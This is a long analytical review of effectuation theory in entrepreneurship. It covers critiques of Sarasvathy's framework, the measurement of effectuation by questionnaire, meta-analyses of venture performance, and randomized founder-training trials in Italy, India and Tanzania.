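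The story of Milton Hershey, which Sarasvathy and Dew used in 2013 to illustrate their approach, fits this criticism well. Hershey's candy businesses had failed in Philadelphia and New York, and his wealthy uncles refused to lend him more money. An aunt then offered collateral for a bank loan, which got his caramel company started, and a large order from a British buyer arrived just in time. Effectuation emphasizes how Hershey used the people he knew. Kitching and Rouse would ask how he came to know someone with collateral. A founder from a poorer family could have asked every relative for help and still not have got the loan.

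Sarasvathy and her co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. They would probably accept some of the criticism, since Sarasvathy had already written that socioeconomic and historical forces constrain and shape entrepreneurs. She could add that the theory starts from a founder's means and isn't meant to explain how the founder got them. It would be reasonable to leave that to other theories. Class may explain why one cook has $50,000 and another has $500, but it doesn't explain why, of two cooks with $500 each, one opens a food stall and the other a cooking school.

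That reply is harder to reconcile with the theory's broader claims. In their answer to Arend and colleagues, Read and colleagues wrote that experience may lead entrepreneurs to a worldview in which "ALL people" can create successful ventures, using only the resources they control and the partners who choose to join them. They did not say that this worldview is always correct, but teaching it to beginners would mislead them if access to resources and partners depends heavily on class.

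Kitching and Rouse's argument about prediction is weaker. They say that a founder who uses causal and effectual logic at the same time contradicts herself, because she must assume that the world is both predictable and unpredictable. But some parts of the world can be predictable while others are not. A chef can know exactly what next month's rent will be and have no idea how many people will want her food.

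Their alternative also needs testing. By their account, no empirical study of venture creation had explicitly taken a critical realist approach, so they drew examples from research done for other purposes. These examples are strong evidence that circumstances matter, but not yet that the full framework explains particular ventures better.

### Does control require prediction?

Sarasvathy's claim that founders can control outcomes without predicting them faces a more basic objection. Arend and colleagues illustrate it with a driver, who has control of a car only if she is constantly and accurately predicting where it will go. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

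1. A founder controls an outcome only if she can choose actions that tend to bring it about.
2. To choose them for that reason, she needs beliefs about what each action will lead to.
3. A belief about what an action will lead to is a prediction.
4. So a founder who controls an outcome must be making predictions.

*A logic of entrepreneurial action without judgment?* (Rapp, Olbrich and Packard, 2025) applies similar reasoning to each principle. A founder might decide that she can afford to lose $20,000, spend it, and then find that she couldn't afford to lose it because a parent needs expensive medical treatment or a hailstorm has wrecked her roof. Her limit depended on a forecast of her own needs. Arend and colleagues point out that she may also lose more than she put in if a customer sues her. Choosing partners requires foresight too, because some people who want to join will do the venture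 more harm than good, and the founder has to judge what each of them would bring.

Defenders of effectuation can best reply by accepting the argument but denying that it weakens the theory much. The chef has to believe that the office manager will still want lunch on Friday, but she doesn't have to estimate what all the offices downtown will spend on lunch over the next five years. Similarly, the umbrella carrier relies on umbrellas but not on weather forecasts. The chef's belief concerns one person she has met, and if it is false, she will find out within days and lose thirty lunches. Arend and colleagues partly anticipate this reply, writing that if effectuation means relying on "local" predictability, that should have been explicit in the theory.

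Sarasvathy has said something close to it. In her 2024 book, she describes effectual techniques as ways to minimize the use of predictive information, which implies that some may remain. But in her article on lean startup from the same year, she writes that prediction is "unnecessary and irrelevant" when control is the strategy. The objection refutes this stronger claim.

"Control" has two meanings in effectuation research, and Read and colleagues concede that researchers have confused them. It can mean a strategy of working with what is already in one's power, such as what to cook and whom to call, or it can mean getting the outcome one wants. The chef needs few predictions to decide what to cook today, but cooking it doesn't give her control over whether she ends up with a business. Only readers who move from the first meaning to the second without noticing will be persuaded by the slogan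 that people who can control the future don't need to predict it.

Founders still have to predict, but they can often replace a few large, distant predictions with many small, near ones. Rapp and colleagues similarly describe effectuation as a series of smaller and more cautious predictions. This works best when the consequences of each step are also small and near. For example, a chef who signs a ten-year lease needs a view about the next ten years, no matter how she found her first customer.

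Rapp and colleagues also dispute Sarasvathy and Dew's claim that entrepreneurship can proceed "without judgment." They argue that all intentional action requires judgment, so effectuation must be a form of it. This is true under their definition of judgment, but it is also true of every other way of starting a company. Their detailed account of what an effectual founder has to predict is more useful.

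### Can any founding story be retold as effectual?

A theory that fits every success story gets little support from any of them. Sarasvathy warns against "just so" stories, in which people look back at a company like Starbucks or Airbnb and pick out whatever supposedly made it succeed. Her reading of Viaweb, which Paul Graham and his partners built from their failed gallery business, is a good test because she is trying to be careful. Using an interview Graham gave to Jessica Livingston, she sorts the episodes among effectuation, lean startup and other approaches, but most of them also fit a label other than the one she chose.

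| Episode | Sarasvathy's reading | Another reading that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The founders try to put art galleries online | Visionary | Effectual: they started from what they could already do |
| They turn the gallery software into shop software | A faint flavor of both effectuation and lean startup, with press forecasts as causal evidence | Mainly causal: they believed a forecast that merchants wanted online shops |
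| They keep going until merchants want shops | Neither effectuation nor lean startup; perhaps luck or visionary persistence | Effectual: they improved what they had, with money from people they knew |
| Fred Egan joins | Effectual: a partner selects himself | Causal: the company was already looking for a chief executive |

The last row shows that a small detail can decide which logic an event fits. Graham said that "we found Fred Egan," then corrected himself to say that Egan had found them. The first version fits causal logic, and the second fits the crazy-quilt principle. Both may be true, since a chief executive can more easily find a company that is looking for one.

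Other details count against an effectual reading. The founders turned down investors who wanted to commit but asked for too much equity. They also put off looking for customers, who frightened them, and wrote more code instead. Sarasvathy reports both facts without classifying them. Refusing the investors is weak evidence, because an effectual founder can turn down a bad deal. But avoiding customers is hard to reconcile with a method built on talking to people and asking for commitments.

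Sarasvathy classifies only part of Viaweb's story as effectual, which shows that the theory doesn't have to count everything founders do as effectual. But she made these classifications herself, after the fact, knowing that the company had succeeded. Someone who wanted to classify more or less of the story as effectual could do so using the same interview.

Supporters of rival theories can do the same. Sarasvathy and Dew also used the story of the Post-it note, which began with a glue that was not sticky enough. A colleague of the glue's inventor later used it to keep bookmarks in place in his hymnal. The product failed when 3M launched it in 1977. A year later the company flooded Boise, Idaho, with free samples, and 90 percent of the people who tried them said they would buy the product. Sarasvathy and Dew read this as a story about using surprises and available means. Rapp and colleagues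 retell it as a story about managers revising their judgments. They reinterpret Hershey's story the same way, though they admit they can't know what he was thinking. A follower of lean startup could call the Boise giveaway a successful experiment.

Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would count as evidence for and against effectuation. They could then apply those rules to records made at the time, include companies that failed, and use coders who don't know how each company turned out. Sarasvathy's test, whether an action reduces reliance on predictive information, is a good place to start. For each decision, a cocould ask which forecast the founders would have had to stop believing to change their minds. By that test, Viaweb's move into online stores looks largely causal, because Graham suggested building them on the grounds that everyone seemed to want them.

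## Do ventures that work effectually perform better?

Most researchers have tested a broader claim about performance than Sarasvathy makes. She expects effectuation to make failures cheaper and successes more innovative, but not to directly change a given venture's odds of success.

The part about failure is almost true by definition. In her 2024 book, Sarasvathy reasons that failures will probably be cheap because nobody loses more than they can afford to lose. But some founders will exceed their limits, and a rich founder can afford a loss that most people would call large. To find out whether effectual founders lose less than planners, researchers would need to know what founders lost on ventures that failed. To test the claim about innovation, they would need to judge how innovative the successful ventures were. The best-known studies mostly look at how well ventures are doing while they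 are still operating.

### Measuring effectuation with a questionnaire

Coding think-aloud recordings takes too long for a study of hundreds of founders. In *Causation and effectuation processes* (2011), Chandler, DeTienne and colleagues therefore developed a questionnaire, which other researchers have since adapted. They interviewed 35 entrepreneurs by telephone to learn how founders describe starting a company, and used that language to write nine statements about causal behavior and eight about effectual behavior. They then mailed the statements to young firms that made electrical or medical instruments, and analyzed replies from 111 founders, who rated how much they agreed with each one.

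Founders who agreed with one causal statement tended to agree with the others, but the effectual statements fell into at least three groups. They did not seem to measure a single thing. Chandler and colleagues rewrote them and sent the new version to plastics manufacturers and software companies. They received 196 replies and settled on five scales.

| Scale | Statements | What founders rate | Cronbach's alpha |
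|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 7 | How much they planned, analyzed markets and chose for the best returns | 0.78 |
| Experimentation | 4 | Whether they tried several approaches, and whether the product changed | 0.78 |
| Affordable loss | 3 | Whether they avoided risking more than they could afford | 0.85 |
| Flexibility | 4 | Whether they let the business evolve as opportunities came up | 0.70 |
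| Pre-commitments | 2 | Whether they relied on agreements with customers, suppliers and others | 0.62 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7, and the scale for pre-commitments is below that.

Chandler and colleagues argue that the four effectual scales don't have to rise and fall together, because each contributes something different to effectuation. A decathlon score works the same way, since a good sprinter need not be a good javelin thrower. That is reasonable, but it makes the total hard to interpret, because two founders with the same score may have behaved quite differently. If high scorers do well, nobody can tell from the total which habit helped them. Chandler and colleagues also concluded that pre-commitments belong to both logics, which makes sense because a founder with a detailed plan has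 just as much reason to sign up customers and suppliers.

The questionnaire also fits Sarasvathy's current account of the theory poorly. She considers an action effectual to the extent that it reduces reliance on prediction, but none of the statements used to measure effectuation mentions prediction. Only one concerns the founder's means, and it is about adapting to the company's resources rather than starting with them. Two of the four statements about experimentation are about whether the product changed from the original idea. Yet Sarasvathy reports that she and her colleagues found only a handful of such changes in more than 200 case studies, because effectual ventures change direction only when somebody makes a large enough commitment. A venture that matched her description could therefore score low on experimentation. In fairness, Chandler and colleagues followed her 2001 article, which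 did recommend experimenting with as many strategies as possible.

Another weakness is that founders had to recall how they behaved during the start-up phase, sometimes several years earlier. Chandler and colleagues left out firms older than five years to limit this problem, but five years is long enough for a founder to start remembering events as neater than they were. Founders may also pick the answers that sound best, as the University of Pretoria thesis *A measure of affordable loss in effectual decision-making* points out, and few people want to deny that they were flexible and took advantage of opportunities.

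In *The measurement of effectuation* (2019), McKelvie, Chandler and two colleagues later reviewed 81 empirical studies of effectuation. They found that researchers differed over basic assumptions, which situations the theory covers, and what to measure and when, and that this made it harder to build on earlier findings. Three of the four had helped write the 2011 questionnaire, so their criticism is not hostile.

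### What the pooled studies found

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) combined results published in the *Journal of Business Venturing* on 9,897 new ventures to estimate how effectuation relates to performance. The review predates the questionnaire, so it used other measures that roughly matched the principles. According to *Get It Together!* (Smolka, Verheul and colleagues, 2016), the review covered 28 studies and found that ventures performed better when founders relied on their means, formed partnerships and made use of surprises. It found no significant link between affordable loss and performance.

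The lack of a link between affordable loss and performance does little damage to the theory, since the principle is meant to limit what founders lose, and there is no particular reason it should make a venture grow. The other results are encouraging but rely on loose proxies for effectuation. Read, Song and Smit measured partnerships by such things as the number of alliances and whether outsiders sat on the board. But a founder can form alliances by listing the ideal partners and pursuing them one by one, which is causal rather than effectual. Promising ventures also find it easier to attract allies, so good performance may have produced some of the partnerships.

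A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021), also found a positive overall relationship between effectuation and firm performance. The relationship was stronger in high-tech industries, in emerging countries and among older firms. The first two results fit the theory if founders in those places face more uncertainty. The third fits less well, because effectuation should help most at the beginning, when founders know least. Older firms have more means to work with, and many of their weaker rivals have already closed, so the result may have little to do with how they make decisions.

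Research on planning is just as encouraging. Smolka and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found a positive link between planning and the performance of small or new firms. Stuart Read and Nicholas Dew, two of effectuation's main proponents, co-wrote one of them. Sarasvathy herself cites a 2003 study in which Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane found that ventures with business plans were less likely to disband and developed their products faster. So even taken at face value, the pooled evidence doesn't favor effectuation over planning.

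### Investors, research teams and beginners

One of the results most favorable to effectuation comes from a 2009 study of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Wiltbank, Read, Dew and Sarasvathy measured how much these investors emphasized prediction and how much they emphasized control. Chandler and colleagues note that the measure used a hypothetical decision about investing in an innovative computer company. According to Smolka and colleagues, the investors who emphasized control had fewer failures and just as many successes.

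This is better than the theory predicts, but it is hard to apply to founders. An investor can spread her money over many companies, while a founder usually has most of her time and savings in one. The direction of causation is also unclear, because an investor whose companies have mostly survived may come to believe she can control what happens to them. The four researchers who ran the study had also developed the theory.

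Research inside large companies suggests that the value of each logic depends on the task. Smolka and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Malte Brettel and others of corporate research and development projects. Effectuation was associated with better output and efficiency in highly innovative projects, while causal decision-making was associated with better results in projects with little innovation. Someone who believed the theory would have predicted roughly this. However, corporate research teams have salaries and a budget whether or not they find a customer.

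Beginners are a fairer test of the advice to start from one's means, because expert founders have unusually good means. *Means versus goals at the starting line* is a study of 160 Dutch start-ups run by novice teams. All the teams were in the same program, which required them to commit time and money and gave them the same rules and the same period to run a business. The researchers surveyed the teams repeatedly and found that those that concentrated on their means performed better than those that concentrated on specific goals. The advantage was smaller for teams that felt sure they had recognized an opportunity, and for teams that used more managerial control over their members' work.

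The ventures all ran under the same rules for the same length of time, so the result has fewer rival explanations than most survey results do. It is good evidence that beginners can benefit from starting with what they have, even without an expert's contacts. But the ventures were temporary, and a team with limited time to trade has an obvious reason to use whatever is available. A company that needs years of development before its first sale might do better with a firm goal. The study also placed means and goals at opposite ends of one scale, so it could not show whether some teams would have done best by paying close attention to both.

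### Using both logics together

Smolka and colleagues did look at the combination. They used a 2011 international survey of university students and picked out those who were already running a company they had founded. After removing incomplete answers, they had 1,453 founders in 25 countries. The founders were 31 years old on average and spent about 31 hours a week on their companies. Most of the businesses were very small. In the group of 2,207 from which the final sample came, median sales were about €12,500 a year, and almost half the founders had no employees.

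Each founder filled in a version of Chandler and colleagues' questionnaire and rated how their sales, market share and profit had developed compared with their competitors', from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The table gives the correlations, where 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

| Scale | Correlation with rated performance | Correlation with causation |
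|---|---|---|
| Causation | 0.36 | – |
| Effectuation overall | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Pre-commitments | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Experimentation | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Flexibility | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Affordable loss | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Founders who scored higher on either logic reported better performance. Considered separately, effectuation accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in performance ratings and causation for about 13 percent. When Smolka and colleagues analyzed both logics together, they described causation's effect as almost twice as large as effectuation's. They were comparing t-statistics (7.10 and 4.10), which indicate how clearly an effect stands out from random noise, so the ratio is only a rough guide to size. Their main finding was that the two logics reinforced each other. Founders who experimented with what they had and also planned tended to report the best results.

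This is plausible, and it fits Sarasvathy's view that people use both logics. A chef might plan her menu and prices for the next three months and still cater a wedding if somebody asks. But the correlations also show that the questionnaire separates the two logics poorly. In this sample, experimentation correlates more strongly with causation (0.55) than with the other parts of effectuation, which are pre-commitments (0.38), flexibility and affordable loss (both about 0.2). Chandler and colleagues had also already found that pre-commitments, the effectual scale with the strongest link to performance, belong partly to causation.

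The founders also rated their decisions and their success in the same survey. Some people choose high numbers for almost everything, and an optimistic founder may believe that she plans well, adapts well and is beating her competitors. Either habit would create positive correlations throughout the table even if neither logic improved performance. Smolka and colleagues defend self-ratings by citing earlier research that found them closely related to objective measures of performance. That supports the ratings' accuracy, but it doesn't remove the bias from having one person supply both sets of answers.

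Another survey, *Effectuation (EF) and Causation (CS) on Venture Performance and Entrepreneurs' Dispositions*, measured performance by annual growth in revenue and profit as well as by founders' opinions. Causation was associated with faster revenue growth, better funding and higher ratings of performance, while effectuation was associated with lower profit growth. This is the least favorable result for effectuation among the main surveys. It counts against teaching effectuation to founders as a way to make money faster, though it doesn't contradict Sarasvathy, who never promised higher profits.

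### Testing decisions instead of self-descriptions

Sonia Koller, Gorkan Ahmetoglu and Ute Stephan tried to avoid relying on self-descriptions by using a situational judgment test, in which people read short, realistic business problems and say what they would do next. The answers correspond to five approaches: planning, using available means, limiting losses, working with partners (which the researchers call co-creation) and making use of surprises. They developed the test over seven studies, including one that began with 176 entrepreneurs in the United Kingdom and followed 93 of them over 14 months. The Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship (SSES) summarized the work in *Stop Asking Entrepreneurs What They Think* (2025).

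Entrepreneurs who favored co-creation later reported more progress. Those who favored causation attracted more funding, and those who favored affordable loss spent less. According to SSES, scores on the older questionnaires were almost unrelated to later success.

Of the results in these studies, the one for affordable loss comes closest to Sarasvathy's claim about cheap failure. Founders who spend less have less to lose if the venture closes, but the study did not compare what founders lost when ventures closed. The link between causation and funding may reflect what investors want as much as how ventures perform. Sarasvathy observes that investors routinely ask for predictions and that most banks require financial projections, so a founder who likes making forecasts has an advantage in raising money even if her forecasts are worthless. The expert founders in the original study hated business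 plans but accepted that they had to write them to get formal funding. In the co-creation result, entrepreneurs judged their own progress, and people who enjoy working with partners may just feel that more is happening.

The test improves on the questionnaire because entrepreneurs have to make a decision, and because they do so before the outcomes are known, so they can't adjust their answers to fit the results. But they may still choose what they think an entrepreneur ought to do, especially if they have taken a course on effectuation. Eighty-three of the 176 entrepreneurs were missing from the follow-up, and some may have dropped out because their ventures had closed. With five approaches and at least three outcomes, a link or two could also appear by chance.

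Effectuation scores from the questionnaires barely correlated with later success, which is a reason to put less weight on Smolka and colleagues' results. If the true correlation were 0.29, as strong as the one they found, a study of 93 people would detect it about four times out of five. The near absence of a correlation suggests that much of the one they found came from asking the same people about effectuation and performance at the same time. A weaker correlation, of perhaps 0.1, could easily have been missed in such a small group.

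### Reverse causation and missing failures

Most of these studies can't establish whether the way founders make decisions affects performance or the reverse. The survey that linked effectuation to lower profit growth has this problem. A company whose profits are falling has good reason to try new products and watch its spending, so its founder would score high on effectuation. A company that is growing quickly can hire managers, set targets and write plans, so its founder would score high on causation. These patterns could produce the survey's result even if neither approach affected performance. Smolka and colleagues report that Hans Berends and others found that small firms developing products relied mainly on effectuation in the early stages and on causation later, so companies that get further have more opportunity to score high on causation.

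Following founders over time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A founder with savings, good contacts or a popular product may find it easier both to recruit partners and to succeed. Smolka and colleagues adjusted for the founder's age and experience and the firm's age, size and industry, among other things, but researchers can't adjust for differences that nobody has measured, such as the quality of the founder's idea.

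The absence of failed ventures is an even bigger gap. Chandler and colleagues took their firms from a business directory and removed 272 of the first 1,334 because of duplicate entries, wrong addresses or disconnected telephones, and 354 of the next 1,500 because of bad addresses. Some of the removed firms had probably gone out of business. Smolka and colleagues included only students who were still running a company.

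Survivorship bias, which weakened the studies of expert founders, can also distort average results. Suppose that 100 founders use one method and 50 of their ventures survive, with average sales of $200,000. Another 100 founders use a different method, and 20 of their ventures survive, with average sales of $300,000. The second method would look better in a survey of surviving firms, even though the first produced more survivors and higher total sales ($10 million compared with $6 million).

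These surveys leave out failed firms, which is an even bigger problem for testing Sarasvathy's own claim that effectuation makes failure cheaper. If effectual founders typically lost $10,000 when they failed and planners lost $100,000, a survey of survivors could still find no difference between the two groups.

Sarasvathy doubts that performance studies should decide what entrepreneurs learn. She argues that schools teach controlled experiments because they follow from the logic of science, not because of how many pupils become scientists. This is a reasonable argument for including effectuation in a general education, but it is less useful to a founder with one venture and limited savings, who wants to know what will happen if she uses the method. Trials that randomly assign founders to different training can answer her question more directly, as long as the researchers also track the ventures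 that close.

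## What happens when founders are trained to work this way?

A trial in Italy avoided two of the main weaknesses of the surveys. Messinese (2022), in *Essays on predictive and non-predictive strategies*, his doctoral thesis at Bocconi University in Milan, randomly assigned 308 new start-ups to three versions of a free online course. One version taught effectuation, one taught a rival method called the scientific approach, and the third taught neither. Random assignment should have spread founders with better ideas or richer relatives about evenly across the three groups. Messinese also counted the start-ups that closed.

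Under the scientific approach, founders state a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them, and stop or change course depending on the results. Two of its main proponents, Alfonso Gambardella and Arnaldo Camuffo, supervised the thesis. Proponents of effectuation did much of the research on effectuation, but if anyone's hopes influenced this trial, those hopes probably favored the scientific approach.

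The founders were beginners. On average they were about 30 years old, with six or seven years of work experience but less than two as managers. The typical start-up was somewhere between analyzing a problem and building a prototype.

### What each group learned

Every start-up received eight sessions, 24 hours in all, between October 2020 and February 2021. About 70 percent of the content was the same for everyone. Founders learned to interview customers and to run surveys and A/B tests, which show two versions of something to different people and compare the responses. They also learned to fill in a business model canvas, a one-page chart of a company's customers, partners, costs and revenues. Four instructors each taught all three groups, at separate times, so that an unusually good teacher couldn't give one method an advantage.

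In the remaining time, the 102 scientific start-ups learned to build a theory and test it. Before a test, founders decided what result the idea had to achieve, so that they couldn't lower the standard afterward. Their instructors taught them to discard ideas that fell short.

The 105 effectual start-ups learned to start from their means, seek early commitments from partners, make use of surprises and limit their losses to what they could afford. They used the canvas as a rough record of how their idea was changing, and paid more attention to partners and resources than to revenues and costs. When someone criticized the product, they were supposed to consider whether that person might join the venture, and to weigh the bad news against what they could afford to lose. Their instructors encouraged them to keep exploring despite bad news as long as they stayed within that limit.

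The other 101 start-ups formed the control group. They learned the same general tools and used them however they liked.

Messinese illustrates the two methods with two of the start-ups. Talia, from the scientific group, was to be an online marketplace for sustainable clothes from small Italian brands. Its founder's theory was that worry about the climate would make shoppers look for sustainable clothes online, that they would distrust the big retailers' green labels, and that small brands would want another way to sell. She interviewed brands, surveyed shoppers on social media and ran A/B tests. She found that young women searched online for sustainable clothes less than she had expected and trusted the existing retailers more. Many of the brands already had their own websites and did not want to sell on someone else's. Since the platform would also have been expensive to build, she gave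 up the idea.

Kora, from the effectual group, made tailored swimwear for young women. The founder had never felt comfortable in swimwear and had learned a lot about fabric and design. She decided how much time and money she could lose, then persuaded her aunt, a dressmaker, to help draw and sew the first pieces. After a tough negotiation, an influencer she had contacted on Instagram agreed to promote the collection and join the venture. But the collection did not sell, and potential customers criticized it harshly. The founder carried on because she could still afford the loss, and eventually launched the business, which was operating when Messinese wrote.

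He chose these cases because they fit his account of the two methods, so they are not evidence that either method works. Kora is also a questionable example of effectuation. In the effectual cycle, a founder who gets no commitment puts that version of the idea on hold and tries another. Sarasvathy advises founders to rely less on forecasts, but a customer's refusal to buy a swimsuit today is not a forecast. Kora's founder followed the affordable loss principle closely, but she seems to have given less attention to the people whose commitment she needed most.

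### Who quit and who earned more

Research assistants phoned the founders about every six weeks until December 2021. By then 89 of the 308 start-ups, or 29 percent, had quit. Messinese's estimates imply that about 33 of these were in the scientific group, 30 in the control group and 26 in the effectual group.

| Outcome | Effectual compared with scientific | Effectual compared with control | Scientific compared with control |
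|---|---|---|---|
| Share that quit | 9.2 points lower | 4.8 points lower | 3.3 points higher |
| Rate of quitting among those still going | 36% lower | 24% lower | 12% higher |
| Average week of quitting | 5.0 weeks later | 4.5 weeks later | 0.4 weeks earlier |
| Information founders felt they had (0–100) | 0.5 points higher | 0.4 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Total revenue per start-up | €3,544 lower | €159 lower | €3,673 higher |

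The average week of quitting covers all the start-ups and apparently counts those that never quit as quitting in week 58, the last week in the data. The five-week gap therefore reflects both how many effectual founders quit and when they quit. The scientific group's 0.4-week lead over the control group could easily be chance.

The differences in quitting are less certain than they look. Messinese reports a p-value of 0.005 for the nine-point gap between the effectual and scientific groups, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But he calculated it by clustering founders who had the same instructor and training. Each comparison has only eight clusters, and this method tends to overstate certainty when there are so few. An ordinary comparison of two groups of about 100 founders, 29 percent of whom quit, has a margin of error of about 12 points. By that standard, a gap of nine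 points or more would turn up about one time in seven even if the two courses had the same effect.

If the gap is real, it mostly shows that founders did what their instructors taught them. One group learned to drop ideas that failed a test, and the other to keep going until they reached a limit. That is still worth knowing, because a short course might easily have changed nothing, but we can't tell from it which group made better decisions.

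The effectual founders felt slightly better informed than the scientific founders, but less informed than the control group. Messinese explains this by the kind of information each group looked for. Scientific founders paid for a few precise tests, effectual founders learned from people they were trying to recruit, and the control group picked up whatever was cheap. The differences are tiny, though, and founders were rating their own knowledge of their industry, customers, competitors and resources.

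He also concludes that effectual founders were less likely to quit when the news was bad. The trial supports the claim that effectual training makes founders more persistent overall, but it is weak evidence about how they respond to a particular piece of bad news. On each call, founders rated how encouraging their recent evidence was. His estimates imply that the effectual group's evidence was one or two points worse than the scientific group's on a 100-point scale, yet fewer of them quit. To estimate how founders reacted to bad news, he assumed that training affected quitting only by changing the evidence founders received. That assumption can't be right, because the effectual instructors had explicitly taught a different rule for when to quit. Read literally, one of the resulting estimates would mean that good news makes founders quit.

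The revenue figures are the most favorable to the scientific approach. They include start-ups that quit, so survivorship bias doesn't explain them, but a few high-earning companies could. Average revenue across all 308 start-ups was only €2,893, most had no revenue at all, and the most successful one earned €124,000. A single company of that size raises its group's average by about €1,200, a third of the gap. The founders in the scientific group had also been working more hours before the course began, about 18 a week compared with 15 in the other two groups. This difference may be due to chance, but Messinese did not adjust for it. Revenue is also a poor measure of success for a nonprofit, so founders of AI safety organizations have more to learn from the results on quitting.

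### Do effectual founders have more breakthroughs?

A later analysis is more favorable to effectuation. Gambardella and Messinese (2025), in *Design- and Theory-Based Approaches to Strategic Decisions*, followed the same start-ups for about a year and a half, calling the effectual method "design-based" and the scientific one "theory-based." Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz (2026) report the article's results in *Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship*, a review of their own research program. Compared with the control group, scientific founders were 6.4 percentage points more likely to quit and effectual founders 5.3 points less likely. The gap of almost 12 points is larger than the thesis's, but still just inside the rough margin of error.

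Gambardella and Messinese found that scientific and effectual training both made founders more likely to commit to an idea. Founders with scientific training whose start-ups survived performed better on average, but effectual training produced more breakthroughs. Survivorship bias can distort the comparison of survivors, so it is less reliable than the thesis's comparison of all founders.

Some of the evidence for breakthroughs comes from patent-based start-ups. According to Costa, in *The Two Opposing Strategies for Decision-Making in Uncertain Conditions*, an article on Bocconi's website, effectual start-ups of this kind had average revenues of more than €17,000 and were 45 percent more likely to commit than scientific ones. This fits Sarasvathy's claims that effectual ventures are more innovative when they succeed and that the method suits highly uncertain situations.

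But probably only a small share of such early start-ups had patents. If the effectual group included ten with patents, one company with revenue of €124,000 would bring their average to €12,400. The researchers also didn't include this comparison in the plan they registered before the trial, *Different Approaches to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (AEA RCT Registry, 2020). The plan lists eleven factors that might change the effect of training, including gender, passion and experience, but not patents. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one in which the weaker method does well. The result is a good reason to run another trial with patent-based start-ups before inventors rely on it to choose effectuation.

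### Why a trial in India found less quitting in every group

*Training and Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Revisited* (Nandkumar, Sirigiri and Srikanth) reports a similar trial with 658 early-stage start-ups at the Indian School of Business. The trial compared scientific training, effectual training, training in heuristics (rules of thumb) and no training. All three kinds of training made founders less likely to quit and increased their revenue. Scientific training was associated with higher revenue but also with more errors of judgment. Heuristics training led to the fewest errors and the most effective changes of direction. Effectual training had moderate effects.

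This need not contradict the Italian trial, in which scientific training made quitting more common, because the two trials used different baselines. The Italian control group took a 24-hour course on starting a company, while one group in the Indian trial took no course. The Indian trial's registered plan, the AEA RCT Registry's *Multiple Approaches to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (2020), also describes a third course that had the same general content as the others but taught no particular method, so students could follow whatever approach came naturally. This appears to be the heuristics training, and it closely resembles the Italian control group's course.

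Suppose that 40 out of 100 founders would quit without training, 25 after a general course, 30 after a scientific course and 20 after an effectual one. Researchers would correctly conclude that all three courses reduce quitting if they compared them with no training, but that scientific training increases it if they compared it with the general course.

A course also gives founders deadlines, encouragement and the company of other founders, any of which might keep them going whatever method they learn. To separate these effects in Italy, researchers would need an untrained group there too. The registered plan included one, with 125 of the 500 start-ups, but the thesis covers only the three groups that took a course, so we can't learn from it whether effectual training is better than no training. The Indian results suggest that it is, and also that a good general course might work just as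 well.

### Do scientific founders quit the right ideas?

The case for quitting early comes mainly from earlier trials of the scientific approach alone. Camuffo, Gambardella and two colleagues ran the first, with 116 Italian start-ups, and described it in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). All the founders took ten sessions of general training, and half also learned to work like scientists. These founders were more likely to quit and more likely to change their idea radically, and they earned more.

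*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) checked these results by combining that trial with three new ones in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Scientific training raised the share of founders who quit by 9.8 percentage points and raised average revenue by about €7,000. It also made founders more likely to change their idea radically once or twice, rather than never or many times.

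Camuffo and colleagues count quitting as a good outcome because it frees time and money for something better. They suggest that scientific training helps founders search efficiently, since a founder with a clear theory knows what she is looking for. This would lead to fewer but better changes of direction. They also suggest that training makes founders doubt their ideas more, since they become better at thinking of ways those ideas could fail. This would lead to more quitting.

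But whether quitting is good depends on which ideas founders abandon, because a course that merely discouraged people would also increase quitting. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) examined this in two of the four trials, with 382 entrepreneurs. According to the 2026 review, the scientific founders recognized the value of their projects more accurately and lowered their expectations sooner before quitting. They also had more new ideas and turned a larger share of their projects into ventures. This is the best evidence that quitting early can be wise, because it covers both what founders gave up and what they did next.

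Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether scientific founders judge their ideas better. In the Indian trial, Nandkumar and colleagues looked at errors of omission, such as dropping a good idea, and errors of commission, such as pursuing a bad one, and found that scientific training increased errors of judgment.

The effect on revenue also varies. The 2026 review reports that Elena Novelli and Chiara Spina found no overall effect among the 261 entrepreneurs in the London trial. Scientific training helped those whose businesses were already well developed, but those with less developed businesses earned less than similar founders in the control group. Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the four trials, concludes that the training seems to increase revenue for established small businesses but that its effect on new ones is unclear in the first 18 months. So a beginner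 who rejects effectuation because scientific founders earned more in Italy would be relying on one of the less consistent findings in this research.

A trial with 151 entrepreneurs in Tanzania tested which part of the scientific approach matters. According to Bocconi University, one group learned to experiment quickly and repeatedly, and the other learned to develop a theory first and then test it. Camuffo and colleagues report that the theory group earned $1,494 more profit than the other group, though the difference in revenue could have been due to chance. The two groups were equally likely to quit. Across eight trials with 1,556 entrepreneurs, founders trained in both theory and experiments had 1.7 times the sales growth of those trained only in experiments.

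These trials are evidence against trying things at random, but not direct evidence against effectuation, because neither group in the Tanzanian comparison learned to set an affordable loss or recruit partners. The results suggest that a founder who works effectually might still benefit from writing down why she expects her venture to work. Kora's founder could have done this in an afternoon while still relying on her aunt and the influencer and keeping to her spending limit.

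### Teaching beginners an expert's method

The experts in Sarasvathy's original study had spent about two decades building companies. The founders taught effectuation in the Italian trial had 24 hours of classes, and only about 30 percent of the content was specific to that method. So the trial is evidence about the effects of teaching effectuation to beginners, but much weaker evidence about whether it works for the people who developed it.

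Experts may also know better than beginners when to use the method, as the four-scenario survey suggested. A beginner who has just learned to keep going after bad news may do so every time, even when an expert would stop.

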